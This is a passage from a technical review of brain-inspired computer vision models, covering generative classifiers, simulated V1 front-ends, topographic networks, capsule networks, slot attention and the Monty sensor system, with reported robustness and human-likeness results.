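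This accounts well for Imagen's human-like errors. It accounts less well for the strong shape bias of Stable Diffusion and Parti, which received larger images. However, these two models' errors were no more human-like than CLIP's, so the evidence for generative classification as a model of human errors comes mostly from Imagen.

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the training objective in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* by keeping the network and data fixed and varying only the balance between predicting labels and modelling images. Shape bias rose steadily with the weight on modelling images, to nearly 70%. A mixture of the two objectives did best on all six comparisons with people, including error consistency. Generative training therefore seems to have some effect of its own. But the fully generative network modelled images without their labels,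 so its poor results aren't evidence against the classifiers of Li and colleagues.

### Cost and faster versions

A generative classifier has to evaluate every candidate label separately, and the diffusion version needs many draws for each. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues saved time on photographs of pets by trying every breed 25 times, keeping the best five, and trying those another 225 times. Classifying one photograph still took 18 seconds, and with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet it took about 1,000 seconds.

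Choosing the noise better can reduce the computing time. *Noise Matters* (2025) describes learning a suitable noise pattern from a few training images per class. On ImageNet, this was more accurate than averaging over five random patterns and took about a quarter of the time, including the time spent learning the pattern.

Another option is to replace diffusion with an autoregressive model, which predicts an image piece by piece and needs only one pass to compute the image's probability given a label. The classifier in Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, came within one point of a diffusion classifier's accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes with 89 times less computation. By their figures, it still needed over 1,000 times as much computation as a ResNet-50.

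Their classifier was much worse on sketches, scoring 34.0%, against 53.7% for the diffusion classifier and 45.5% for the ResNet-50. Chen and colleagues concluded that the robustness of diffusion classifiers probably comes from learning to remove noise rather than from generative training as such.

A later result counts against this. *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk, 2026) had an autoregressive model predict the pieces of each image in 20 random orders and averaged the results. The largest model scored 45.9% on sketches, compared with 36.7% for a diffusion classifier of similar size. It was also more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs and up to 25 times faster. A smaller model that always went row by row scored only 30.1% on sketches, so the fixed order may have made earlier autoregressive classifiers less accurate.

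### Hospitals and backgrounds again

Sudakov and colleagues also repeated three of the comparisons by Li and colleagues with a different diffusion model, using vision transformers as the discriminative classifiers. They again found gains on the celebrity and satellite photographs. On the worst celebrity group, the smaller diffusion classifier scored 60.1%, while a vision transformer trained in the ordinary way scored 34.2%.

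The gain at the unseen hospital disappeared. The two diffusion classifiers correctly classified more than 99% of slides from familiar hospitals but only 58.6% and 52.5% of those from the new one, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training gave 58.1% and 53.8%. The autoregressive classifiers with random orders did far better, at 78.3% and 76.3%. Li and colleagues had themselves found that a larger diffusion model did worse at the new hospital. A hospital would have to test a particular generative classifier before assuming it would be safer on its slides.

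Backgrounds can still mislead these classifiers. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion with a version of CLIP that used the same text network. On 20 ImageNet classes, changing the background's colour lowered Stable Diffusion's accuracy from 91.4% to 76.8%, and changing its texture lowered it to 72.4%. CLIP's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 92.0% and 90.1% respectively.

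They attribute this to the scoring rule, which adds up the error over the whole image, so a large background can outweigh a small animal. The same weakness appeared in scenes with several objects. Stable Diffusion chose the right caption 95.3% of the time when the wrong one misnamed the largest object, but only 58.5% when it misnamed a smaller one. CLIP's accuracy fell less, from 99.7% to 76.8%. But Stable Diffusion was less likely than CLIP to give one object the colour or shape of another.

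The success on Waterbirds seems to conflict with this, since the shortcut there is also the background. The results may differ because the Waterbirds training data included a few birds of each kind against the unusual background, so that background was not very improbable under the right label. The altered backgrounds in the later test were improbable under every label, so small differences in how badly the model predicted them could determine its answer.

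## Copying the circuits of the visual system

Feedback networks and generative classifiers borrow general ideas about how people perceive. Other networks copy measured properties of the visual system more literally. Neuroscientists have recorded from single cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) since the 1950s, so it is one of the easiest parts to copy in detail.

### A simulated V1 in front of an ordinary network

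In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues first measured how well the internal activity of 30 networks predicted the responses of 102 V1 cells in macaque monkeys. The networks that predicted these responses better also kept more of their accuracy under weak adversarial attacks, with a correlation of 0.85.

They then built VOneNet, which replaces the first layers of an ordinary convolutional network with a simulated V1. The simulated V1 processes an image in three stages, and its weights are set in advance and don't change during training.

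The first stage consists of Gabor filters, which are small striped patches that fade out towards the edges. Up to a constant, each filter has the form

g(x, y) = exp(−x′²/2σ₁² − y′²/2σ₂²) · cos(2πf x′ + φ),

where x′ and y′ are the coordinates rotated to the filter's preferred orientation. The frequency f sets how closely the stripes are packed, φ shifts them sideways, and σ₁ and σ₂ set the size and shape of the patch. Instead of learning its filters, VOneNet draws their orientations, frequencies and sizes at random from the distributions that physiologists have found in V1.

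The second stage imitates two types of V1 cell. Half of the 512 channels are simple cells, which pass on a filter's positive responses and replace negative ones with zero. The rest are complex cells, which combine two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. If the filters' responses are a and b, the complex cell's response is proportional to √(a² + b²).

If the image contains stripes that line up exactly with the first filter, then a = 1 and b = 0. Shifting the stripes by a quarter of a cycle gives a = 0 and b = 1 (or −1), and shifting them by half a cycle gives a = −1 and b = 0. The simple cell's responses are 1, 0 and 0, while the complex cell's response is the same in all three cases. A complex cell therefore detects stripes of a certain orientation regardless of their exact position within its patch.

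The third stage adds random noise. A real V1 cell responds a little differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and the variance of its spike count is roughly equal to the mean. VOneNet scales its units to an average response of 0.324 spikes, the figure for real cells over 25 milliseconds, and adds noise whose variance equals the size of the response. For an average response, the noise has a standard deviation of √0.324, or about 0.57, which is larger than the response. The noise stays on during training and use, and later layers have to combine many units to get a reliable signal.

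A trained layer then compresses the 512 channels for the rest of the network, which trains on ImageNet in the usual way. Dapello and colleagues compared a VOneNet based on ResNet-50 with an ordinary ResNet-50 and two other versions, one trained on attacked images and the other on images with misleading noise and altered textures.

| Network | Attacked images | Corrupted images | Ordinary images |
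|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.4% | 38.8% | 75.6% |
| Trained on attacked images | 52.3% | 32.3% | 62.4% |
| Trained on noise and altered textures | 17.3% | 52.6% | 74.1% |
| VOneNet | 51.1% | 40.0% | 71.7% |

VOneNet beat ResNet-50 by 18 points on the average of attacks and corruptions, which is the paper's headline figure. Nearly all of that gain came from the attacks, where VOneNet gained about 35 points. It gained only 1.2 points on corruptions and lost 3.9 on ordinary images. The result on corruptions is probably more relevant to a hospital with a new scanner, because the scanner changes the images without anyone trying to mislead the network.

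The attacks were also very weak. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) later tested a slightly modified VOneNet in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*. Its accuracy was 62.6% when an attacker could change each pixel by at most a quarter of one brightness step out of 255. It fell to 30.4% with a whole step and 1.2% with four. They also found that training on attacked images gave better protection on average once stronger attacks were included, but reduced accuracy on unaltered images much more.

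### Which part of V1 helps

Dapello and colleagues also removed or changed one part of the simulated V1 at a time and retrained the network. Removing the noise had by far the biggest effect. It lowered accuracy on attacked images by 30.6 points, to only about four points above ResNet-50's, but raised accuracy by 1.5 points on corrupted images and 2.6 points on ordinary ones. An engineer who cares about corruptions but not attacks would therefore do better without the noise.

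The noise explains only part of the effect, because adding it to an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half of VOneNet's total improvement. Besides confusing the attacker, the noise must have led the later layers to learn something more robust, because more than half of the gain remained when the researchers trained VOneNet with noise and then switched it off for the attacks.

The other parts had smaller effects. Removing the simple cells lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 4.8 points, while removing the complex cells mainly lowered accuracy under attack, by 4.5 points. Removing the filters for fine stripes raised accuracy on corrupted images by 1.9 points but lowered it on ordinary ones by 4.7. The gain makes sense for noise and blur, which damage fine detail most.

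In one test, the researchers kept all the cells but made the filters less like V1, drawing their properties evenly from the biological range instead of matching how common each kind of cell is. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points on corrupted images and hardly changed under attack, so most of the benefit did not depend on copying V1 exactly. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues the opposite. It used much smaller photographs, 64 pixels wide, and a version of VOneNet adapted to them, which might explain some of the disagreement.

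The original correlation also does little to explain what makes VOneNet robust. Dapello and colleagues point out that versions with and without noise predict V1 responses about equally well, even though their accuracy under attack differs by 30 points.

Fixed filters may also help by making some shortcuts harder to learn. In other experiments, networks with fixed banks of Gabor filters relied less on shortcuts and tolerated noise better than networks that learned all their filters. They also gained around 20–30% in accuracy on new kinds of test images. VOneNet gained much less on corrupted images, but the tests were too different to compare directly.

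A possible reason is that a learned filter can specialise in a single pixel that gives away the label, whereas a Gabor filter adds up light over a larger patch and responds only weakly to one pixel. If so, Gabor filters protect only against shortcuts they hardly detect. They would still respond to grass behind a cow or a metal marker on an X-ray, because both have plenty of edges.

### Adding the retina

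Cells in the retina and in the relay between it and V1 adjust the visual signal before it reaches V1. Piper and colleagues added a simulation of this processing in front of VOneNet's V1 and called the result EVNet.

It first adapts to the overall light level by replacing each pixel value x with (x − x̄)/x̄, where x̄ is the average over the image. A pixel of 60 in an image that averages 40 becomes 0.5. If half as much light reaches the camera, the values are 30 and 20, and the result is still 0.5. The next filters subtract the light in a wider surround from the light at a central spot,

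w(r) = exp(−r²/r_c²) − k · exp(−r²/r_s²),

where r is the distance from the centre, r_c and r_s are the radii of the centre and surround, and k is the relative strength of the surround. These filters respond to local differences and largely ignore even areas. EVNet then divides each response by a measure of the contrast nearby and adds noise.

The researchers trained ordinary ResNet-50s, VOneNets and EVNets on ImageNet, three copies of each, and tested them on many kinds of changed images.

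| Test | ResNet-50 | VOneNet | EVNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 75.4% | 72.9% | 70.4% |
| Noise | 29.2% | 35.9% | 39.6% |
| Blur | 34.6% | 34.8% | 37.5% |
| Weather effects | 36.1% | 32.6% | 30.6% |
| Drawings | 20.9% | 30.5% | 33.9% |
| Sketches | 23.3% | 23.1% | 22.7% |
| Shape bias | 18.8% | 31.6% | 48.9% |

The network did become more robust to noise and drawings, since its accuracy on them rose while its accuracy on ordinary images fell. But each added stage made it worse under weather effects such as fog and snow, which are among the changes a self-driving car is most likely to meet. Oddly, accuracy improved by 13 points on drawings but not at all on sketches. A program made the drawings from ImageNet photographs, while the sketches came from the web, so the drawings may be more like a corruption than a new style.

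*Making neural networks more neural*, a commentary by Freeman (2026), reports a better result for sketches. It describes a network by Kang and colleagues with hard-wired filters in its first layer. After training on photographs, the network performed well on sketches, whereas conventional networks did not. This approach can therefore work on sketches, but one successful design doesn't show that the benefit is general.

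Piper and colleagues also tested whether the simulated circuits add anything to better training. They used PRIME, a method that alters the training images in many random ways. PRIME alone raised an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images from about 39% to 52.6%, and slightly raised its accuracy on uncorrupted images. Adding the simulated retina and V1 raised accuracy on corrupted images to 53.2%, and on drawings, sketches and similar images from 42.8% to 44.2%. Under attack, the circuits more than doubled accuracy, from 14.3% to 30.7%. For ordinary corruptions, though, PRIME alone provided most of the circuits' benefit and a much larger gain overall.

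EVNet performed about as well after the researchers removed its simulated V1. Accuracy rose from 41.9% to 42.7% on corrupted images and from 70.5% to 71.6% on ordinary ones, and fell by two percentage points under weak attacks. This doesn't contradict the earlier gains from V1, because the retina stage has its own filters and noise, which could provide the same benefit.

Removing another part of the network showed that it can become more human-like on shape bias, a standard measure of perception, while getting worse at recognising images. The retina stage has two pathways, one of which carries colour. Removing the colour pathway greatly increased shape bias, but accuracy fell by seven points on corrupted images and almost ten on ordinary ones.

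### Training a cortex stage by stage

VOneNet copies the cells of V1 but trains the rest of the network in the ordinary way, with backward error signals that the brain probably doesn't use. In *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026) trained three stages of an AlexNet, each with its own loss, so that no error signal would pass from one stage to another. The stages correspond to V1 and two later areas, V2 and V4. This part of the training uses no labels.

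The training data are short artificial videos. A program takes two random crops of an ImageNet photograph and moves gradually from one to the other over eight frames, as if a camera were panning and zooming. It also varies the brightness and contrast, turns some frames grey and adds noise to some.

Each stage learns to give similar outputs for neighbouring frames of one video and different outputs for different videos. A small extra network turns the stage's activity for each frame into vectors, which the program averages over a central region of the image and scales to length 1. The program then averages the results over the middle two frames for the V1 stage, the middle four for V2 and all eight for V4. The central region also grows with each stage, so later stages must handle bigger changes.

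This gives one average, or centroid, per video. The centroids of a batch of videos form the columns of a matrix C, and the loss is

L = −‖C‖\*,

where ‖C‖\* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. It is large when the centroids are long and point in different directions. If two frames of a video produce identical lists, their average has length 1, but if the lists are at right angles, it has length only 0.71. Two centroids of length 1 give a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. Lowering the loss therefore makes the frames of a video agree while keeping the videos apart.

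To test recognition, Yerxa and colleagues froze the first one, two or three stages and trained the remaining layers of an AlexNet on labelled ImageNet photographs. They tested the networks on the altered images that Geirhos and colleagues had used to compare networks with people. The baselines were other AlexNets, some with random weights in their frozen layers.

| Network | Accuracy on altered images | Error consistency with people |
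|---|---|---|
| V1 stage frozen | 46.1% | 0.172 |
| V1 and V2 stages frozen | 48.5% | 0.186 |
| V1, V2 and V4 stages frozen | 45.3% | 0.165 |
| Ordinary training | 43.4% | 0.165 |
| Trained on attacked images | 39.1% | 0.176 |
| First layer random and frozen | 43.9% | 0.173 |
| First two layers random and frozen | 39.5% | 0.169 |

The network with the V2-like stage did best on both measures. It was substantially less accurate than the ordinary AlexNet on unaltered photographs, so better general accuracy does not explain its lead on the altered ones.

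Some of the five-point gain may come from the altered training frames rather than from learning stage by stage. The new stages trained on frames with noise, altered contrast and missing colour, and the test includes noisy, low-contrast and grey pictures. The ordinary AlexNet came already trained from a software library. A fairer baseline would be an AlexNet trained in the ordinary way on the same videos.

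The random networks also make it less clear that V2 is the most important area to copy. A network with a random first layer slightly outperformed the fully trained one on altered images. Compared with random layers frozen to the same depth, the V1 stage added 2.2 points, the first two stages 9.0, and all three stages 12.5. By that comparison the V4 stage is the most useful, but its network scores lower overall because fewer layers are left to learn the labels.

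Yerxa and colleagues also compared the networks with recordings from monkeys. The new model predicted cell responses in all three areas better than the ordinary AlexNet and about as well as the AlexNet trained on attacked images. But the network trained on attacked images had the lowest accuracy on altered images of any fully trained network in the comparison, so a network can evidently predict cell responses well without handling altered images well.

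All these scores are low by current standards. CLIP's error consistency with people was 0.28 on the same kind of test. The experiment is good evidence that a network can learn useful features without passing error signals between stages, but it doesn't yet provide evidence that the method would improve a strong modern network.

### Neighbouring units with similar weights

A convolutional network uses the same filters at every position. A brain can't do this, because nothing copies a change in one cell's connections to cells elsewhere. The brain also has a spatial layout that convolutional networks lack. Neighbouring V1 cells tend to respond most strongly to similar orientations, and later areas have clusters of cells that respond mainly to faces or to places.

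The all-topographic neural network, or All-TNN, reproduces this layout. Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, arranged the units of each layer on a flat sheet and let every unit learn its own weights. They then trained the network to minimise

classification loss + α · smoothness loss,

where the smoothness loss is higher the more the weights of neighbouring units differ. The constant α sets how much this counts. With α = 0, neighbours are free to learn unrelated features, while a very large α would push all units towards the same one.

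After training on photographs of 565 kinds of things, the first layer had smooth maps of preferred orientation, including pinwheels, where all the orientations meet at a point, as they do in V1. The last layer had clusters for faces, tools and scenes. Neither the maps nor the clusters appeared in convolutional networks or with α = 0, so natural photographs alone are not enough to produce them.

The All-TNN with α = 10 classified 36.0% of test images correctly, compared with 43.2% for the convolutional network. A network with separate weights but no smoothness loss reached 36.9%, so most of the drop comes from giving up shared filters. Without them, a network has to learn the same feature, such as a whisker, separately at each position.

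In return, the All-TNN uses less energy by one measure. Lu and colleagues estimated that if the networks consisted of biological neurons, the convolutional network's activity would use about 16 times as much energy as that of the All-TNN with α = 10. This isn't a saving in electricity on an ordinary computer, where an All-TNN has to store separate weights for every position. Separate weights also account for most of the estimated saving, since the version without the smoothness loss already used only about a tenth of the convolutional network's energy.

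Lu and colleagues then tested whether the All-TNN shares people's spatial biases. Thirty people saw objects for 40 milliseconds at one of 25 positions on a screen and chose among 16 categories. For each category, the researchers mapped how accuracy varied with position, and correlated the human maps with those of the networks. The correlation was 0.31 for the All-TNN, 0.24 for the version without the smoothness loss and 0.10 for the convolutional network. Variability in the human data limited the highest achievable correlation to about 0.87.

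Part of this agreement could come from a general bias towards the centre, which people and networks might share for any object. To rule this out, the researchers compared how the maps differed between categories. On this measure, the All-TNN's correlation with people was 0.19 and the convolutional network's was 0.02, against a ceiling of 0.67. The All-TNN is clearly more like people, but it captures only a small part of the human pattern. When the researchers trained the All-TNN without labels, its accuracy rose to 41.0% and its maps stayed smooth, but the category-specific agreement disappeared.

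These results show only that the networks resemble the visual system, and the biases might even be a disadvantage under distribution shift. A network that recognises objects best where they usually appear will do worse when they appear elsewhere in images from a new camera. Sharing filters across positions, which no brain does, protects against this problem.

Some evidence suggests that a spatial layout can also make networks more robust. In *Beyond topography*, Truong and Hasson report better robustness in convolutional networks whose next-to-last layer is arranged on a grid and whose training losses link neighbouring units. In a conference talk, *Weight-similarity Topographic Networks Improve Retinotopy and Noise Robustness*, Truong and Hasson (2025) reported that encouraging neighbours to have similar weights helps against noise. The EPFL NeuroAI Lab in Switzerland used a smoothness loss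 to give a larger model, Topo-Omni, areas for faces, scenes and written words. It compared these areas with human brain scans, so the result concerns brain-like organisation rather than accuracy on changed data.

### A sharp centre and eye movements

The All-TNN developed something like a fovea, although Lu and colleagues hadn't built one in. Units near the middle of each layer learned varied features, while those at the edges learned similar ones. When the researchers shifted all the training photographs towards the bottom right, the varied region moved with them, so its position depends on where the useful information is.

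They then switched off a quarter of the units. Accuracy fell from 35.9% to 10.2% when the units came from the varied regions, but only to 29.1% when they came from the uniform ones. The network could therefore devote fewer resources to the edges of the image, as the eye does, with a moderate loss of accuracy.

Other designs build in a sharp centre of vision. The network receives a coarse version of the whole image and a detailed view of one small part, then selects the next part to view in detail. For a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a coarse version of 200 by 200 pixels and three detailed patches of the same size contain 160,000 pixels in total, or 16% of the original.

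This saves computation and could reduce the influence of the background, because the network would receive most of the grass around a cow only at low resolution. But the network learns where to look from its training data. If the metal marker on an X-ray predicts the diagnosis, the network is likely to learn to look at the marker first.

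## Representing parts, objects and viewpoints

Simulated V1 cells and smooth cortical maps do not specify how a network should represent a whole object. One proposal is to represent it as parts in known spatial relations. A mug, for example, is a cylinder with a handle on its side, whatever the viewpoint. A network that encodes this relation need not treat a photograph of a mug from an unusual angle as a wholly new pattern, because the parts and their arrangement are the same.

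Some matrix algebra shows why this could work. Let the matrix T describe a part's pose (its position, size and orientation) relative to the viewer, and let M describe the whole object's pose relative to that part. The whole object's pose relative to the viewer is then TM. When the viewer moves, every part's pose is multiplied by the same matrix V, so T becomes VT. The prediction for the whole becomes VTM, which is its pose from the new viewpoint. M doesn't change, so a network would have to learn it only once.

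Convolutional networks can recognize a feature in different positions because they use the same filters across the whole image. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, point out that other kinds of change require either more filters or more training images, and that the number needed grows exponentially with the number of kinds. If rotation, width, height and slant each had ten possible values, a network would need 10⁴, or 10,000, versions of each filter to cover every combination.

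### Capsules and routing by agreement

Sabour and colleagues built CapsNet, a network of capsules. Each capsule is a group of units that represents one kind of part or object and outputs a vector, or list of numbers. The vector's length, always below 1, represents the probability that the part or object is in the image. Its direction represents properties such as size, slant and stroke thickness.

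CapsNet's first layers turn an image of a handwritten digit into 1,152 lower capsules of eight numbers each. Above them are ten capsules of 16 numbers each, one for every digit. Each lower capsule i multiplies its output uᵢ by a learned matrix Wᵢⱼ to predict the output of each digit capsule j:

ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼuᵢ.

Routing by agreement determines how much each prediction counts. Every prediction has a score bᵢⱼ, which starts at zero, and the network goes through four steps, usually three times:

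1. Turn each lower capsule's scores into shares that add up to 1: cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ)/Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ).
2. Add up the predictions for each digit capsule, weighted by these shares: sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼûᵢⱼ.
3. Shrink the sum to a length below 1 without changing its direction: vⱼ = (‖sⱼ‖²/(1 + ‖sⱼ‖²)) · sⱼ/‖sⱼ‖.
4. Change each score according to how well the prediction agrees with the result: bᵢⱼ ← bᵢⱼ + ûᵢⱼ · vⱼ.

Suppose one lower capsule detects a loop and another detects a curved stroke, which could form a 6 or a 9. Both predict (2, 0) for the 6. For the 9, the loop predicts (0, 2) and the stroke predicts (0, −2), perhaps because the loop fits a 9 leaning left and the stroke fits one leaning right. In the first round every share is 50%, so the weighted predictions add up to (2, 0) for the 6 and (0, 0) for the 9. The output for the 6 has length 0.8, so its score with each lower capsule rises by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.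 Its share of each capsule then rises to 83% in the second round and 97% in the third. By then the output for the 6 has length 0.94, and the output for the 9 is still zero.

*The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) proves that the procedure converges, though it could still converge on the wrong assignment of parts to wholes.

These steps don't force a capsule's numbers to describe a pose. To encourage this, Sabour and colleagues also trained CapsNet to redraw each digit from the output of the correct capsule. Changing a single number in that output could then make the redrawn digit wider or its strokes thicker.

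### Distorted and overlapping digits

Sabour and colleagues trained CapsNet and an ordinary convolutional network on digits at random positions, then tested both on affNIST, which adds small rotations, stretches and slants. Both networks scored about 99.2% on undistorted digits, but on the distorted ones CapsNet scored 79% and the ordinary network 66%.

Another test used pairs of digits whose bounding boxes overlapped by 80% on average. CapsNet's error rate was 5.2% with three rounds of routing and 7.5% with one, compared with 8.1% for a convolutional network. But the training set consisted of 60 million such pairs, so this test doesn't show that capsules solve the superposition problem, where a network has trained only on single patterns.

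CapsNet did less well on photographs. An ensemble of seven CapsNets had a 10.6% error rate on CIFAR-10, about the same as the first convolutional networks tried on it. Sabour and colleagues suggest this is because CapsNet tends to represent everything in an image, and the backgrounds in these photographs vary too much for that.

The success on digits also depended on a weak baseline. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) note that the ordinary network had smaller filters than CapsNet and lacked global average pooling, a common step that averages each filter's responses over the whole image. They compared several networks on affNIST, training each until it reached about 99.2% accuracy on undistorted digits.

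| Network | Accuracy on distorted digits |
|---|---|
| Original convolutional network | 66% |
| CapsNet | 79% |
| CapsNet without routing | 81.8% |
| CapsNet without routing, with shared matrices | 93.2% |
| Convolutional network with large filters and average pooling | 94.1% |

Removing the routing made CapsNet slightly more robust. Using the same matrices for all the lower capsules helped much more. Gu and colleagues explain this by showing that sharing the matrices amounts to averaging over the image, which discards the parts' locations. Capsules are supposed to preserve those locations.

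On overlapping digits, a convolutional network with large filters scored 97.1% and CapsNet scored 95.2%. Routing helped here, since removing it lowered CapsNet's accuracy from 93.3% to 90.1% when there was less training data. Average pooling, which had worked well on distorted digits, did much worse than CapsNet on overlapping ones. Gu and colleagues therefore needed a different convolutional network to beat CapsNet on each task, and they acknowledge that none of these networks was best on every task.

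*Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm* (2019) also casts doubt on routing. It compared five routing methods against links that were all equal or random. Only one method ever performed better, and only slightly. Switching a trained network from routing to equal or random links improved its performance.

### Why capsules did not scale

One obstacle is the number of weights. The matrices for a single digit contain 1,152 × 8 × 16 = 147,456 weights, so the same design would need about 147 million in this layer alone for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, even with images of only 28 by 28 pixels.

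Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, found a more basic problem after training 121 versions of CapsNet. The links between parts and wholes should depend on the image, since the same stroke can belong to a 6 in one image and a 9 in another. But in a version with several layers of 16 capsules, the links in the middle layers hardly changed from image to image. More than half of the capsules in the third and fourth layers were dead, because the training signal that reached them was too weak. Distorting a digit also changed the lengths of the capsules' outputs, although the digit was still there. The best capsule network they knew of scored 60.1% on ImageNet, while the leading networks scored over 90%.

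Parts and wholes could still be the right representation even if CapsNet is a poor way to learn it. *SynDaCaTE* (Levi and van der Wilk, 2025) tested this with artificial images in which lines make up characters, so the true parts are known. CapsNet needed more training images than a modern convolutional network to reach the same accuracy. When another network gave both of them information about the parts, they needed far fewer images and did about equally well. CapsNet's main difficulty was therefore getting from pixels to parts, the step before routing. For the step from parts to wholes, a transformer with at least two attention layers had less than a tenth of the error of the other methods. This weakens the case for special designs, because attention layers are already standard, although these simple line drawings are very different from photographs.

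Geoffrey Hinton, one of CapsNet's inventors, has since proposed GLOM, a design without routing. *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (Hinton, 2021) explains that a network has fixed connections but every image has a different hierarchy of parts. GLOM gives each location in the image one vector for each level of the hierarchy. In a picture of a face, locations on the nose and the mouth would have different vectors at the level of parts and the same vector at the level of the face.

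GLOM remains largely untested. *Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts* (2022) tests a small version on objects made of ellipses. *Modern GLOM* (2026) revives the idea and describes a problem with building such hierarchies inside a network: the higher layers tend to produce the same vector for different wholes.

### Slots that compete for an image

Slot attention divides a scene into objects without trying to find their parts. In *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) start with a small set of vectors called slots, each of which can represent any object, whereas a capsule represents only one kind of thing.

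An ordinary network first turns the image into a list of features xᵢ, one for each location. The slots sⱼ start at random values, and learned matrices k, q and v convert features and slots into a common format with D numbers. Each feature then divides its attention among the slots:

aᵢⱼ = exp(mᵢⱼ)/Σₗ exp(mᵢₗ), where mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ)/√D.

With two slots, a feature that matches the first with a score of 2 and the second with a score of 0 goes 88% to the first and 12% to the second. The shares add up to 1 across the slots, so one slot can get a larger share of a feature only if another gets a smaller share. Each slot then takes the average of the features v(xᵢ), weighted by its shares, and a small network uses this average to update the slot. After three rounds, each slot should hold one object.

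Training requires no labels. Each slot produces its own part of the picture, and the loss measures how far the combined image is from the original. On artificial scenes of simple shapes, the slots separated the objects almost perfectly, scoring 98.8% on one dataset, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is a perfect match. All slots work the same way, so a user can add more of them for scenes with more objects than the training images had.

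Real photographs are harder for slot methods. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, say that existing methods depend too much on low-level features and have a limited ability to capture contours and shapes. This resembles the texture bias of ordinary networks. According to *QASA* (2026), the DINOSAUR method works better on real images because its slots reconstruct the features of a large pretrained network instead of pixels. This improvement therefore depends on the kind of broad training that slots might have replaced.

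### Whether separate objects help under shift

In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested slots on new combinations of familiar properties. For example, a network might train on red cubes and blue spheres, then have to answer questions about blue cubes. The researchers compared the features of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, with seven slots trained to reconstruct those features. A transformer used either the features or the slots to answer questions about artificial scenes in three styles.

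With a small transformer, slots raised accuracy on new combinations by 6 to 12 percentage points in one style and changed it by less than 2 points in the other two. With a larger transformer, the original DINOv2 features were 1 to 4 points better when training had included many combinations, and the difference was at most 0.4 points when it had included few. Slots also did better with fewer training images. But the slots had already been trained on images from each artificial world, and the DINOv2 features had not, which may account for some of the slots' advantage.

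Separating the objects perfectly would not have been enough either. Kapl and colleagues gave one transformer a list of the true properties of every object instead of an image. In one style, it answered almost every question about new combinations correctly when trained on many combinations, but struggled to reach 80% when trained on few. More varied training data helped every method. For nearly all of them, about 16,000 images from the most varied set were at least as useful as 40,000 from a set with half the variety.

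Slots may not be the best way to separate objects. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a segmentation model, trained on about 151,000 images, to mark the pixels that belong to each object. It outlined objects in artificial scenes much more accurately than slots did. The researchers then cut each object out of its photograph, put it on a grey background and used CLIP to classify it.

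This should remove any shortcut in the background, but a photograph yields several cut-outs, and the program has to choose one. In the paper's main results, it chose the cut-out for which CLIP gave the correct label the highest probability, which requires knowing the answer, as the researchers acknowledge. They also tried choosing the cut-out that five versions of CLIP were least uncertain about.

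| Images | CLIP, whole photograph | Slots, label unknown | Segmentation, label unknown | Segmentation, label known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 83.6% | 83.8% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 87.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 100% |
| ImageNet-D, misleading backgrounds | 17.6% | 52.4% | 60.4% | 68.0% |
| ImageNet-9, random backgrounds | 91.9% | 84.0% | 88.6% | 95.2% |

The fair comparison is between the first column of figures and the two after it. Isolating objects from the background helps a great deal when the background causes CLIP to make many errors, and segmentation does at least as well as slots on every dataset. On ImageNet-9, where CLIP was already accurate, both methods lowered its accuracy.

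Rubinstein and colleagues also used cut-outs to examine why CLIP does worse on animals in unusual places, such as polar bears on dirt. The gap was 15 points with whole photographs and still 8.5 points with the backgrounds removed, so more than half of it seems to come from something other than the background, such as harder poses or poorer views of the animals.

### Monty's moving sensor

The Thousand Brains Project, a research group in California, has built a system that learns the three-dimensional shape of each object by moving a sensor over it. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) calls the system Monty, after the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who proposed that the cortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit, the cortical column. The group theorizes that each column learns models of whole objects through movement.

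*Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Monty, whose sensor covers only a small patch of an object. The sensor reports the patch's location, the direction in which the surface faces and curves, and features such as colour. A learning module stores these readings as points in a reference frame, a set of coordinates attached to the object. During training, the researchers give Monty the object's identity and orientation.

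To recognise an object, the module keeps a list of hypotheses, each consisting of an object, a rotation R and a location x on the object. It works out the possible rotations by comparing the first reading with the stored points, so it can consider rotations that never occurred in training. When the sensor moves by v, the module updates each location:

x ← x + R⁻¹v.

If the sensor moves 4 cm to the right and the hypothesis is that the object has turned 90° anticlockwise, the new location is 4 cm further down in the object's own coordinates. The module compares what it senses with what it has stored at that location. Evidence for the hypothesis goes up if the surface orientation matches and down if it doesn't. A matching colour also adds evidence, but a mismatched colour never subtracts any, so shape matters more.

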